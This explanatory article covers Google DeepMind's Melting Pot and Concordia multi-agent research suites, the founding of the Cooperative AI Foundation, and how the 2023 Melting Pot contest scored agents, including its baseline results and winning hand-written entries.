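# Melting Pot and Concordia: Google DeepMind's tools in philanthropically funded multi-agent research

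## Cooperative AI and the organisations behind the two suites

Melting Pot and Concordia are open-source software suites for studying how artificial agents behave in groups. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (Google DeepMind since 2023), released Melting Pot in 2021 and Concordia in 2023. Both support research in Cooperative AI, which aims to make AI systems better at cooperating with one another and with people, and at helping people cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that began with a philanthropic commitment of $15 million, worked with the laboratory to build a public contest on each suite at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. The Melting Pot contest took place in 2023. The Concordia contest followed in 2024 and drew 197 participants and 878 submissions, according to *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025).

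Google DeepMind wrote the test software, the charity CAIF helped turn it into contests, and academics entered them. Entrants designed agents but had no say over the games or the scoring. Those choices mattered beyond the prizes, because CAIF's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, expressed the hope that the Concordia contest would "establish consensus on metrics for cooperation". Academics also helped organise the contests. Researchers from MIT worked on both, and others from UC Berkeley and University College London joined them for the Concordia contest.

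### Agents, benchmarks and held-out tests

An agent, in this research, is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its behaviour by trial and error. The environment returns a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) places several agents in a shared environment. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the others also change as they learn, so a behaviour that earned high reward early in training may earn little later.

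Agents that learn together may also develop habits that work only among themselves. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves in small ways such as inching forward at an intersection.

Melting Pot is a suite for MARL, whereas Concordia is for agents that run on language models. A language-model agent uses a model trained on a large body of text. Code around the model, known as a scaffold, describes the situation in words, keeps a record of earlier events and treats the model's reply as the agent's next action. The agent's designer can change its behaviour by rewriting the prompts or the memory, without further training.

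A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets different groups compare their results. In a held-out test, the designers withhold some of the tasks from the people building the systems, so that a high score cannot come from memorising the answers. This is easy in image recognition, where designers can label extra pictures and set some aside. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), DeepMind's researchers credited such tests with "channeling competition between research groups, and driving progress". They also observed that nobody had yet tried to build a benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning that prioritised generalisation, meaning good performance in unfamiliar conditions, above everything else.

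Part of the reason was that a new test environment is a small world that someone has to program, which takes far more labour than labelling an image. A company laboratory with its own engineers can presumably do this work more easily than a university group can. A benchmark that groups compete on also steers their efforts towards the tasks its builders happened to pick.

### Why individual and group interests diverge

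Dafoe and colleagues sort interactions by how far the parties' interests agree. Under pure common interest, anything that raises one party's payoff also raises the others'. Under pure conflict, one party's gain is always another's loss, as in chess. Most of the range between these extremes consists of mixed-motive situations, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, so the parties could gain from cooperating but those gains are hard to secure.

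A public-goods game illustrates the difficulty. Four players each receive 10 coins and decide, without consulting one another, whether to keep them or put them all into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four players, including any who gave nothing.

| Number of others who contribute | Payoff to a player who keeps the coins | Payoff to a player who contributes |
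|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 25 | 20 |

Keeping the coins pays 5 more in every row, so a player who cares only about their own total will keep them whatever the others do. If all four players reason this way, each finishes with 10 instead of the 20 they would have had if everyone had contributed.

The same conflict appears in a family of games. If there are *n* players and the organiser multiplies the pot by *m*, each coin a player contributes changes the contributor's payoff by *m/n* − 1 and the group's total by *m* − 1. In the example, the contributor loses half a coin and the group gains one. Individual and group interests conflict whenever *m* is between 1 and *n*. If *m* exceeds *n*, contributing also benefits the contributor, so there is no conflict.

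Even a slight divergence in agents' interests can ruin the outcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for the agent that chose the lower level (or 2 each if they chose the same). If both choose 7, both receive 9. An agent that drops to 6 receives 10 and leaves its partner with 6. From any shared level above 0, an agent can gain by going one level lower, until both choose 0 and receive 2. This is the game's only equilibrium, the one outcome from which neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone.

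Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms, which take only the learner's own payoff into account, would converge on that outcome. Playing such games repeatedly can help, because an agent that exploits its partner may face retaliation later. But repetition typically creates many possible equilibria, only some of them cooperative, and the agents still have to arrive at the same one. Researchers therefore cannot assume that training will produce cooperation, and they need a way to measure whether it has.

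Machine learning had given such situations relatively little attention. Dafoe and colleagues classified papers on multi-agent problems by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", then counted citations. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning directed around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. They acknowledge that keywords are a rough proxy, but the result is consistent with the field's best-known successes in Go, StarCraft and two-player poker. Two-player games of pure conflict are also unusually easy to analyse mathematically, which may explain their popularity better than any belief that they resemble real life.

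### The 2020 research agenda

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* turned this gap into a research programme. Its authors prepared it for the first Cooperative AI workshop, at NeurIPS in December 2020, though their first draft dates from August 2019. They organised the subject around four capabilities, which they illustrated with self-driving cars:

- **Understanding** other agents' beliefs, aims and abilities. A car needs to recognise that another driver is urgently trying to cross several lanes.
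- **Communication**, including where the parties have reason to mislead each other. A car should grasp what a police officer's wave means, and be able to warn others of debris on the road.
- **Commitment**, meaning ways to make promises credible. A driver waiting for a parking space might let other cars pass if they could guarantee not to take it.
- **Institutions**, such as norms, laws or a well-designed congestion charge, which make cooperation easier for a whole population.

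Dafoe and colleagues took agents' basic preferences as given and asked how parties with different preferences could still do well together. They largely set aside the problem, central to much work on AI alignment, of making a machine pursue what its human principal intends. They also devoted a section to possible harms. Agents that cooperate well can collude against outsiders, as firms do when they fix prices. The skills that make promises credible also make threats credible. And cooperation often relies on punishment or rivalry, so it is hard to train agents to cooperate without also training them to punish or compete. Their working hypothesis was that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill would nonetheless do more good than harm, partly because improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They presented the conditions under which this holds as an open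 question.

The field's first broad agenda had eight authors, seven of whom gave DeepMind as an affiliation: Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. Larson also listed the University of Waterloo. The first author, Allan Dafoe, was then at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and later took a research post at DeepMind.

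This background affected the content, as the authors acknowledged. They described themselves as "especially impressed by and immersed in" deep learning and reinforcement learning. From that perspective, they wrote, the field would need training environments in which cooperative capabilities were "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". That comes close to a specification for a suite like Melting Pot, which DeepMind released seven months later. The short interval suggests that the call for new environments and the first major response to it came from the same research culture. It does not establish that the paper led to the software, since work on such a suite may well have been under way already.

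DeepMind did not invent the subject. Dafoe and colleagues credit the computer scientist Sarit Kraus with arguing in 1997 that researchers should study mixed motives as well as pure common interest, and they point to two other statements from 2020 with overlapping aims. Conitzer and Oesterheld, both at Carnegie Mellon University, hold that the field's theoretical foundations should come from game theory. Their agenda includes questions such as how programs might cooperate if they could read each other's code, and researchers can pursue much of it with proofs instead of a software suite.

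### How the Cooperative AI Foundation began

On 4 May 2021 Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel published a commentary in *Nature* with Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, whom the 2020 paper had thanked for their advice. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. The commentary also announced CAIF. GovAI credits the 2020 paper with the charity's creation, stating on its page *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation". CAIF became a company on 30 June 2021, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document* entry, and a registered charity in December 2022.

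The $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019. It renamed itself Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry, and is now Macroscopic Ventures. In a statement on an early website of the Cooperative AI Foundation, the funder said its purpose was to support research on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations". It endorsed the charity's mission of improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity, but mentioned no benchmark, contest or company, which suggests that it chose the subject and left the method open. In September 2021 it also committed $3 million to help establish Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon.

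CAIF's first board had five members:

- **Allan Dafoe**, first author of the 2020 paper and later the board's chair.
- **Eric Horvitz**, chief scientific officer of Microsoft.
- **Gillian Hadfield**, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto.
- **Dario Amodei**, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic in the same month that *Nature* carried the announcement.
- **Ruairi Donnelly**, who appears as president of the funder's own board in Swiss register data that OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures* page reproduces without a date for the post.

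Dafoe, Horvitz and Amodei each worked at an AI company for at least part of their time as trustees. The funder also invested in Anthropic's first funding round, according to the EA Forum's *Anthropic* entry. The charity therefore always had industry ties, but to several competing companies and not only to DeepMind.

CAIF's first outline of activities included plans to fund "novel benchmark environments and metrics of cooperative success", and it also considered hosting tournaments. It had little capacity to build benchmarks itself, and so had an obvious reason to adopt an existing suite. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2022) accounts show an average of three employees in the second half of 2022, when preparations for a contest were already in progress.

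The meaning of the charity's central term, cooperative intelligence, was also still unsettled. Its governing document defines the term as "methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation", and CAIF says on its website that defining the skills involved needs further research. The contest organisers later used the term more narrowly, for an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. Scoring agents on this ability required particular games and partners, and both contests used Google DeepMind's software as the starting point.

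### Timeline, 2020–2026

CAIF and Google DeepMind continued to work together after the contests, most recently on the joint funding call that CAIF announced in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and the first Cooperative AI workshop at NeurIPS |
| May 2021 | Announcement of CAIF and its $15 million commitment |
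| June 2021 | Incorporation of CAIF |
| July 2021 | Release of Melting Pot |
| December 2022 | Registration of CAIF as a charity |
| 2023 | Release of Concordia |
| December 2023 | Melting Pot contest at NeurIPS |
| December 2024 | Concordia contest at NeurIPS |
| June 2026 | Joint funding call by CAIF, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency |

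## How Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot's designers avoided most of the work of programming new test worlds by changing an agent's partners instead. Other agents are part of each agent's environment, so a familiar game becomes a new task when its partners change. The designers could train groups of partners in advance, reserve them for testing, and get many tests from each game.

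*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* illustrates the aim with a manufacturer of self-driving cars that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, or most of the traffic. The cars have to handle unfamiliar vehicles in both situations. DeepMind's researchers also wanted them to pass a "universalization test" of what would happen if everyone behaved as a given car does.

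A research group trains a set of agents, the focal population, in one of Melting Pot's games. An evaluator then places some of these agents in the same game with background agents they have never encountered, and records the average reward that the focal agents earn.

### Training on a substrate

The designers call a game without its players a substrate. Mathematically, it is a partially observable general-sum Markov game. At each step, every player sees part of the game's current state, chooses an action and receives its own reward. The next state depends on the current one, all the players' actions and chance. "General-sum" means that the players' rewards need not add up to a fixed total, so the same format covers pure conflict, pure common interest and mixed motives. The agents must discover the rules by playing.

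Clean Up, a substrate for seven players, is a public-goods game played on a map. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect in an orchard. Dirt builds up in a nearby river, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow. Players can remove dirt, but only from close by, so they have to leave the orchard to clean and earn nothing while they do. They can also fire a beam that removes another player from the game for 50 steps. An outside developer's version, documented on the page *Clean Up*, keeps the original settings. Apples stop growing once dirt reaches a threshold of 0.4, and after the first 50 steps a clean patch of river becomes dirty with probability one half at each step.

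Research groups can train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. They may let agents see one another's rewards and observations during training, but not during the test. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) write in *Melting Pot 2.0* that "anything goes" provided that nobody trains on the test scenarios. The public suite relies on researchers to follow this rule, because anyone can download the background agents. For the 2023 contest, the organisers created new scenarios and withheld them.

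### The score

A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and a fixed number of places for focal and background agents. The evaluator fills each place by drawing a policy at random from the appropriate population. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, given what the agent has seen and done so far. The main score is the focal per-capita return:

*R̄*(*f* | *M*, *c*, *g*) = (1/*m*) × Σᵢ *c*ᵢ E[*R*ᵢ(*π* | *M*)], summed over players *i* = 1 to *N*

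- *M* is the substrate and *N* its number of players.
- *f* is the focal population and *g* the background population. Each is a probability distribution over policies.
- *c* is a list of *N* ones and zeros, in which *c*ᵢ is 1 if player *i* is focal and 0 if player *i* is a background agent.
- *m* is the number of focal players.
- *π* is the set of policies drawn for one episode, that is, one complete play of the game.
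- *R*ᵢ(*π* | *M*) is the total reward that player *i* can expect in such an episode, and E averages it over the random draws.

If four focal agents collect 30, 20, 20 and 10 apples while three background agents collect 50 each, the score is 80/4 = 20. The background agents' 150 apples are not counted.

### Resident and visitor modes

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents, and the scenarios test whether the focal agents keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents join them. In one 2021 Clean Up scenario, four focal agents play with three free riders that eat apples and never clean. The focal agents have to do all the cleaning and still get back to the orchard in time to eat.

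In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and need to adapt to the background agents' habits. Another Clean Up scenario places three focal agents among four altruists, which spend their time cleaning and rarely eat. The focal agents should collect apples, since further cleaning would waste their time. A focal population that scores well in both scenarios must contain agents that can work out from the others' behaviour whether they need to clean the river. Some scenarios have equal numbers of focal and background agents and belong to neither mode.

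Drawing agents at random puts specialists at a disadvantage. For example, training on Clean Up might produce two agents that always clean and five that always harvest. All seven play together in every training episode, so the river stays clean and the group does well. But a test scenario might have room for only one of them, alongside six background agents. If the evaluator draws a harvester and the background agents do not clean, the harvester finds no apples. If the evaluator draws a cleaner, the cleaner earns almost nothing even when the background agents keep the river clean, because it never goes to the orchard.

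More focal places reduce this risk but don't remove it. With four, the chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%. If the other three players are free riders, the orchard fails in all of those episodes.

The 2021 suite also checked for this weakness directly with universalisation scenarios, in which the evaluator draws a single policy and gives a copy to every player. Agents trained with the V-MPO algorithm to maximise the group's average reward earned 188.6 each in Clean Up during training, but 13.5 when copies of one policy filled all seven places. In a game about running two cycles of chemical reactions, rewards for agents trained with another algorithm, OPRE, fell from 237.9 to 1.5. The researchers concluded that some of the OPRE agents had learned to rely on others to do a particular part of the work.

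The researchers deliberately penalised specialists because they wanted agents that would remain useful in any combination. A car manufacturer, for example, cannot choose which of its cars meet at a junction. Agents can still divide the work if they settle who does what during the episode. For a team whose members will always work together, however, fixed specialisation may be best, and Melting Pot's scores will understate its value.

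### How the designers build background agents

The designers also train most background agents by reinforcement learning, but with rewards that the designers choose. The software records events, such as a player zapping another or eating an apple, and a designer can attach a reward to any of them. In the team game Capture the Flag, for example, the designers gave 1 point for zapping an opponent, 5 for picking up the opposing team's flag and 25 for capturing it. Such detailed rewards make learning much easier for background agents than for focal agents, which receive only the game's own reward.

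A designer can also shape an agent indirectly. In Commons Harvest, a game where apple patches die if players pick them bare, some background agents became quick to zap others after training with companions that earned extra reward for zapping. For a berry-planting game, the designers instead chose agents that already tended to plant a certain colour.

Conditional behaviour, such as cleaning only when others clean, is harder to produce with a single reward, so the designers use what they call puppets. They train one neural network to pursue several goals, switching the goal at random intervals and rewarding the network for following the current one. During the game, a short hand-written program chooses the goal using rules of the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour". For example, a puppet in Clean Up can learn to clean and harvest through training, then follow hand-written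 rules for when to do each.

This method lets the designers test for abilities that no existing agent has. In one version of Commons Harvest, two players must each guard one entrance to a room of apples and trust each other not to overharvest. Current algorithms rarely learned this, so the researchers penalised background agents during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The agents learned to stay on their own side, guard it and harvest it sustainably. They would look like trustworthy partners to a focal agent, although they had learned nothing general about trust.

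Before using a background agent, the designers run 10 to 30 episodes with a mix of familiar and unfamiliar partners and reject the agent if it does not do what they trained it to do. They also try to train it with partners that resemble likely focal agents, because a background agent that fails with unfamiliar partners would be of little use. These checks cover individual agents, and mistakes can still occur when someone assembles a scenario. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, one Clean Up scenario in the 2023 contest used the wrong puppet, and a scenario for another game was an exact duplicate.

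### Whose idea of reciprocity?

Reciprocity is easy to define in a simple repeated game. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move, does very well in tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose between cooperating and exploiting the other. But Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* that tit-for-tat does not transfer easily to situations where cooperation is spread over time and space. In Clean Up, no single move amounts to cooperating, so a designer has to decide how much cleaning by others deserves cleaning in return, and over what period.

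The answers differ between games and even between versions of the same game. The table also includes Coins, a two-player game in which each player earns 1 point for any coin they collect, but a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes one of that player's colour.

| Background agent | Rule |
|---|---|
| Clean Up 2021, reciprocator | Cleans if at least one other player cleans |
| Clean Up 2021, "suspicious" reciprocator | Cleans if at least two others clean |
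| Clean Up 2022, reciprocator | Cleans if at least two others clean |
| Clean Up 2022, "suspicious" reciprocator | Waits until at least three others clean |
| Coins 2022, generous reciprocator | Takes coins of any colour for 150 steps if its partner takes three wrong-coloured coins within 150 steps |
| Coins 2022, harsh reciprocator | Takes coins of any colour for 100 steps after a single wrong-coloured coin |
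| Prisoner's Dilemma 2021, "grim" reciprocator | After two defections against it, tries to defect against everyone until the episode ends |

If an agent and one partner were cleaning, the 2021 reciprocator would join them immediately. A suspicious reciprocator from 2022 waits for a third cleaner, so the pair alone could never get it to help. Both rules are reasonable readings of "I will if you will", but an agent's score depends on which one the designer picked.

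The designers' view of free riding also affects what the scenarios test. A free rider in Clean Up never cleans, whatever happens, so persuasion and punishment cannot change its behavior. Scenarios with free riders therefore test whether the rest of the group can do the cleaning, but they are a poor test of whether the group could have shared the work more fairly.

The best response to a background agent is not always cooperative. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a single focal agent joins seven unconditional cooperators, and according to the designers' notes, a rational agent should exploit them. Against the grim reciprocators, the designers suggest cooperating until near the end, then defecting when there is no time left for retaliation. This is consistent with Melting Pot's aim of covering competition and deception as well as cooperation. A high score across the suite therefore shows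 skill in dealing with others, which is broader than cooperativeness.

### Normalised scores

Raw returns are hard to compare, since a good result might be 5 points in one game and 200 in another. The researchers therefore place each return on a scale between the worst and best reference results for the same scenario:

normalised score = (return − worst) / (best − worst)

If the worst reference result is 20 and the best is 120, an entrant with a return of 95 scores (95 − 20)/(120 − 20) = 0.75.

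For the lower end, the researchers used an agent that acts at random. For the upper end, they trained "exploiters" directly on the test scenario, which other agents were not allowed to do. They expected these two to produce the worst and best results, but where another agent did worse or better, they used its result instead. The contest took its reference points from the 2022 baseline results, so an entrant could score above 1 by beating them all (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). In the example, a return of 130 would give 1.1.

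An agent can score near 1 without mastering a scenario. The exploiters maximise only their own reward, and in Clean Up with three free riders they earned nothing, because none of them cleaned. In Coins the problem was at the bottom of the scale, where the random agent did so badly that everything else looked good by comparison. If, hypothetically, the worst result were −300 and the best 20, an agent that earned nothing would score 0.94. Agapiou and colleagues inspected the agents' behaviour in Coins and found that none had learned to cooperate, despite their high normalised scores.

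### Baseline results from 2021 and 2022

The researchers ran three existing algorithms as baselines. A3C was a well-established method for training single agents, and V-MPO was a newer general-purpose method. OPRE was designed for games with several players and chose among a set of learned sub-behaviours. The researchers also trained a "prosocial" variant of each, which received the group's average reward instead of its own. All agents trained for a billion steps per substrate. The results are now mainly of historical interest, and several entrants in the 2023 contest beat the best baseline on the contest's four games.

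In 2021 V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. Clean Up shows how much an average can hide. These are the raw focal per-capita returns:

| Algorithm | In training | Visiting altruists | Hosting free riders | Copies of one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OPRE | 0.0 | 330.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| V-MPO | 0.0 | 280.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| A3C, prosocial | 36.9 | 380.3 | 3.5 | 20.9 |
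| OPRE, prosocial | 72.8 | 290.7 | 18.7 | 16.7 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 188.6 | 354.5 | 28.4 | 13.5 |

The self-interested agents never learned to keep the river clean and earned nothing in training. Among altruists, they still earned up to 330.6 because their partners did the cleaning. A good return in that scenario is therefore weak evidence that the focal agents can cooperate. The scenario with free riders separates the algorithms better, because only the prosocial agents earned anything in it.

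Across the whole suite, however, prosocial agents did worse than self-interested ones. The researchers suggested that sharing a reward among everyone makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped. They also suggested that prosocial agents never learn to protect themselves because they meet only cooperators in training.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma substrate, prosocial A3C agents earned 20.0 in training, compared with 7.1 for self-interested agents. Among unconditional cooperators, the prosocial agents earned only 5.7, while the self-interested agents earned 30.9. The prosocial agents scored lower there because the scenario rewarded exploiting others, not because they were exploited themselves.

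The order changed in 2022. A3C, slightly modified and renamed ACB, came first, V-MPO second and OPRE third. Agapiou and colleagues thought the main cause was PopArt, a component that rescales rewards of very different sizes, which V-MPO had used in 2021 and the other two had not. They also cited new scenarios and changes in their computing set-up. If such a component can reverse a ranking, the ranking is weak evidence of which algorithm is better at social behaviour, and the researchers warned against treating it as definitive. Other findings were more stable. In Clean Up, again only prosocial agents did significantly better than random, and in several groups of games no algorithm generalised at all.

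### From 21 substrates to more than 50

*Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) announced the first release, with 21 substrates and over 85 scenarios. Version 2.0 followed in 2022 and added support for games in which players have different roles. In the berry-planting game, for example, eight players now prefer red berries and eight prefer green. Google DeepMind currently lists over 50 substrates and over 256 scenarios.

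Version 2.0 expanded Melting Pot and, according to Ecosyste.ms, replaced every substrate, scenario and background agent from the first version. Clean Up kept its name and basic rules, but its turn-taking background agents switched tasks every 200 steps instead of every 250, and its reciprocators became more demanding. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. The universalisation test is missing from both the project's current list of aims and the nine Clean Up scenarios in version 2.0.

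### What every user inherits

Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners in a familiar physical world. Agapiou and colleagues wanted to isolate an agent's response to new partners, and if the map or rules had also changed, the cause of a failure would have been unclear. Leibo and colleagues wrote that earlier research had paid far less attention to changes in partners than to changes in surroundings such as weather or lighting. Keeping the physical world familiar also made it practical to run many tests.

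Policies do not transfer between Melting Pot's games, called substrates, so researchers train a separate focal population for each one. A good average score across games is therefore evidence about the training method, but it does not show that any single agent can carry its social skills from one game to another.

Melting Pot's environments are also two-dimensional grids. They run on an engine that Beattie, Köppe and colleagues (2020), in *DeepMind Lab2D*, presented as easier to program and understand than three-dimensional simulators. They argued that a grid loses little of what matters, just as the video game Pong captures something essential about table tennis with three moving rectangles. A simple two-player game ran at about 250,000 frames per second on one processor core, and they judged two-dimensional simulation to be affordable for smaller laboratories.

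These reasons justify the grid better than they justify how agents perceive it. In most games, a player sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, mostly in front of it, as an image of 88 by 88 pixels. It must learn to recognise apples, dirt and other players before it can cooperate, and researchers can't tell from a low score which part it failed to learn. In 2022, agents in the cooking games scored close to random. Agapiou and colleagues thought this was because it was hard to discover the recipe without the extra training rewards that most earlier studies had used.

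The agents also have no language. The researchers acknowledged in 2021 that communication was the largest area of existing research they had left out, and saw no reason others could not add it later. The gap is still substantial, because communication was one of the four capabilities in the 2020 research agenda.

The main score counts only the focal agents' reward. The researchers wanted one clear measure that would work in every game, and they didn't use the total reward of all players because it is always zero in games of pure conflict. For researchers interested in practical applications, they proposed secondary measures, including the background agents' average return and how equally those agents share it. A fall in the background agents' return could indicate harm to the people around a deployed system.

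The score can rise even when the group's total reward falls sharply. Suppose four focal agents earn 40 each and three background agents earn 30 each, for a total of 250. If the focal agents instead earn 45 each and leave the others with nothing, the total drops to 180, but the score rises from 40 to 45. The score also doesn't measure how evenly the focal agents divide their reward. In a version of Commons Harvest with enclosed patches of apples, a few agents can seize the patches and shut everyone else out. Agapiou and colleagues noted that agents that took turns might produce just as much with less inequality, but that the score would not reflect this. The organisers of the 2023 contest still ranked entrants by focal return alone.

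## The 2023 Melting Pot contest and how its winners scored

The Melting Pot contest opened on 31 August 2023 and ended with a session at NeurIPS on 15 December, according to the timeline of AIcrowd (2023), the Swiss competition platform that hosted it. Researchers from CAIF, MIT and Google DeepMind organised it. Each team submitted a focal population of agents for each of four games, and the organisers ranked the teams by the reward those agents earned among unfamiliar partners. A set of hand-written programs came first, ahead of every entry whose agents had learned to play.

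### The four games

Earlier contests had each dealt with one part of cooperation, such as negotiation or teamwork with unfamiliar partners. Trivedi and colleagues wanted a broader test, so they chose four varied, solvable Melting Pot substrates in which a group could not reach the best outcome without cooperating.

| Substrate | Players | Where interests conflict | Public scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
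| Clean Up | 7 | Someone has to leave the orchard to clean the river | 9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Players gather green resources (cooperate) or red ones (defect), then meet in pairs, and their payoffs depend on what each has gathered | 6 |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players earn reward from walls they claim, and can break into other rooms and eliminate their owners for good | 4 |
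| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Some players prefer red berries and others green, but a colour ripens faster the more common it is | 3 |

The organisers gave entrants a starter kit with a working baseline, and most entrants built on it. The kit also shrank the agents' view from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11, with one pixel for each square of the grid. This sped up training with no significant loss of performance, which helped teams with little computing power.

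The contest invited work in multi-agent reinforcement learning, but AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) let entrants design agents however they preferred, as long as the agents did not connect to anything outside the test.

### Turning cooperative intelligence into a score

The organisers adapted their definition of cooperative intelligence from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's older definition of intelligence, which rates an agent on how well it does across many environments. They added other agents and the requirement that the agent promote social welfare. They said they were aiming for "differential progress", meaning progress in skills that help cooperation more than they help agents in general. This aim reflected the 2020 agenda's warning that cooperative skills can also be used to coerce.

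They then wrote the quantity that the contest would estimate as a formula:

*CI*(*F*) = ∫ *R̄*(*F*(*M*) | *S*) d*P*(*S*)

- *F* is a training method, which takes a substrate *M* and produces a focal population *F*(*M*).
- *S* is a scenario.
- *P* is a probability distribution over scenarios that the organisers considered relevant to cooperation.
- *R̄* is the focal per-capita return.

Cooperative intelligence is the average reward that a method's agents earn across scenarios weighted by *P*. To rank the entries, the organisers normalised each return, averaged the results across the scenarios in each game, and then averaged across the four games. Each game counted for a quarter of the total, however many scenarios it had. In the public set, one Allelopathic Harvest scenario carried as much weight as three Clean Up scenarios.

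The organisers defined social welfare as the sum of all players' returns, *w* = Σᵢ *R*ᵢ, including those of the background agents, but did not include this sum in the score. They tried to account for it by using only scenarios in which an agent *could* reach its goals while promoting social welfare. That restriction would be enough only if agents had no other way to earn a high return. The Cooperative AI Foundation made that stronger claim on its *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023) page: "to attain a high per-capita return, agents must engage in cooperative behaviour".

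The public scenarios already gave some reason to doubt it. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, focal agents visited a population of unconditional cooperators, and Melting Pot's designers had advised exploiting such cooperators.

### From 600 participants to 23 finalists

The contest attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams, but only 73 teams submitted agents in the first phase and 23 reached the final. The larger figures presumably include people who signed up but never submitted an agent, so 73 is the better measure of how many teams took part.

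| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalisation | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During development, teams could download the public scenarios, study the background agents and submit twice a day. In the ten-day practice phase, they saw their scores on 12 hidden scenarios, three from each game, and could adjust their agents in response. Each team then chose up to three of its submissions for the final, and the best of them determined its rank.

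The practice phase was a late addition, since the official rules had described only two phases. In its announcement, AIcrowd described the practice scenarios as similar to those in the final, but Trivedi and colleagues write that the organisers drew them from the final set of 51. This weakened the final test, because teams could try out changes against almost a quarter of it, up to 20 times at two submissions a day, although they never saw the code of the agents they were facing.

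*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the results, reports that the organisers tested eight weaker finalists on only 20 episodes instead of the full 80. This makes the lower end of the ranking less precise but hardly affects the top.

### The winning programs

Team Marlshmallows came first with a separate set of hand-written rules for each game. In two of the games, its agents began by identifying which other players were teammates.

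The organisers had banned communication between agents, but agents could still recognise teammates by watching them move. In Territory: Rooms, each agent started by turning on the spot and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. It treated neighbours that did the same as teammates and any others as outsiders. Agents that met later fired the beam again as a greeting. Since there were only eight other players to greet, anyone who fired it more than eight times had to be an outsider. After the opening sequence, the agents broke through walls to take more territory. They attacked any outsider they could reach, staying out of its range and taking advantage of the pause before it could fire again.

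In Clean Up, the agents first lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others in line went to pick apples. A cleaner left for the orchard after 20 steps without seeing dirt, or after seeing enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). It returned to the river after three steps on the grass without seeing an apple. Agents that had not reached the wall in time became extra cleaners.

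This was a good way to deal with Melting Pot's penalty for specialists, because the agents divided the work after the episode started and switched jobs when others were already cleaning.

The other two programs were cruder. In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents turned berries red and zapped green players who came within range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, they looked for red resources, which represent defection, and took green ones only when they could see no red. They could not recognise teammates in this game, so they would have defected against one another too. That may be why the winning entry did worst in this game of the eight entries that Trivedi and colleagues examined in detail.

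Trivedi and colleagues say the hand-written approach succeeded because the games' rules were fairly intuitive, so a developer could watch the agents play, spot a mistake and correct it. They suggest that trained agents would have had the advantage in games with more complicated rules. This is plausible, but the contest did not test it.

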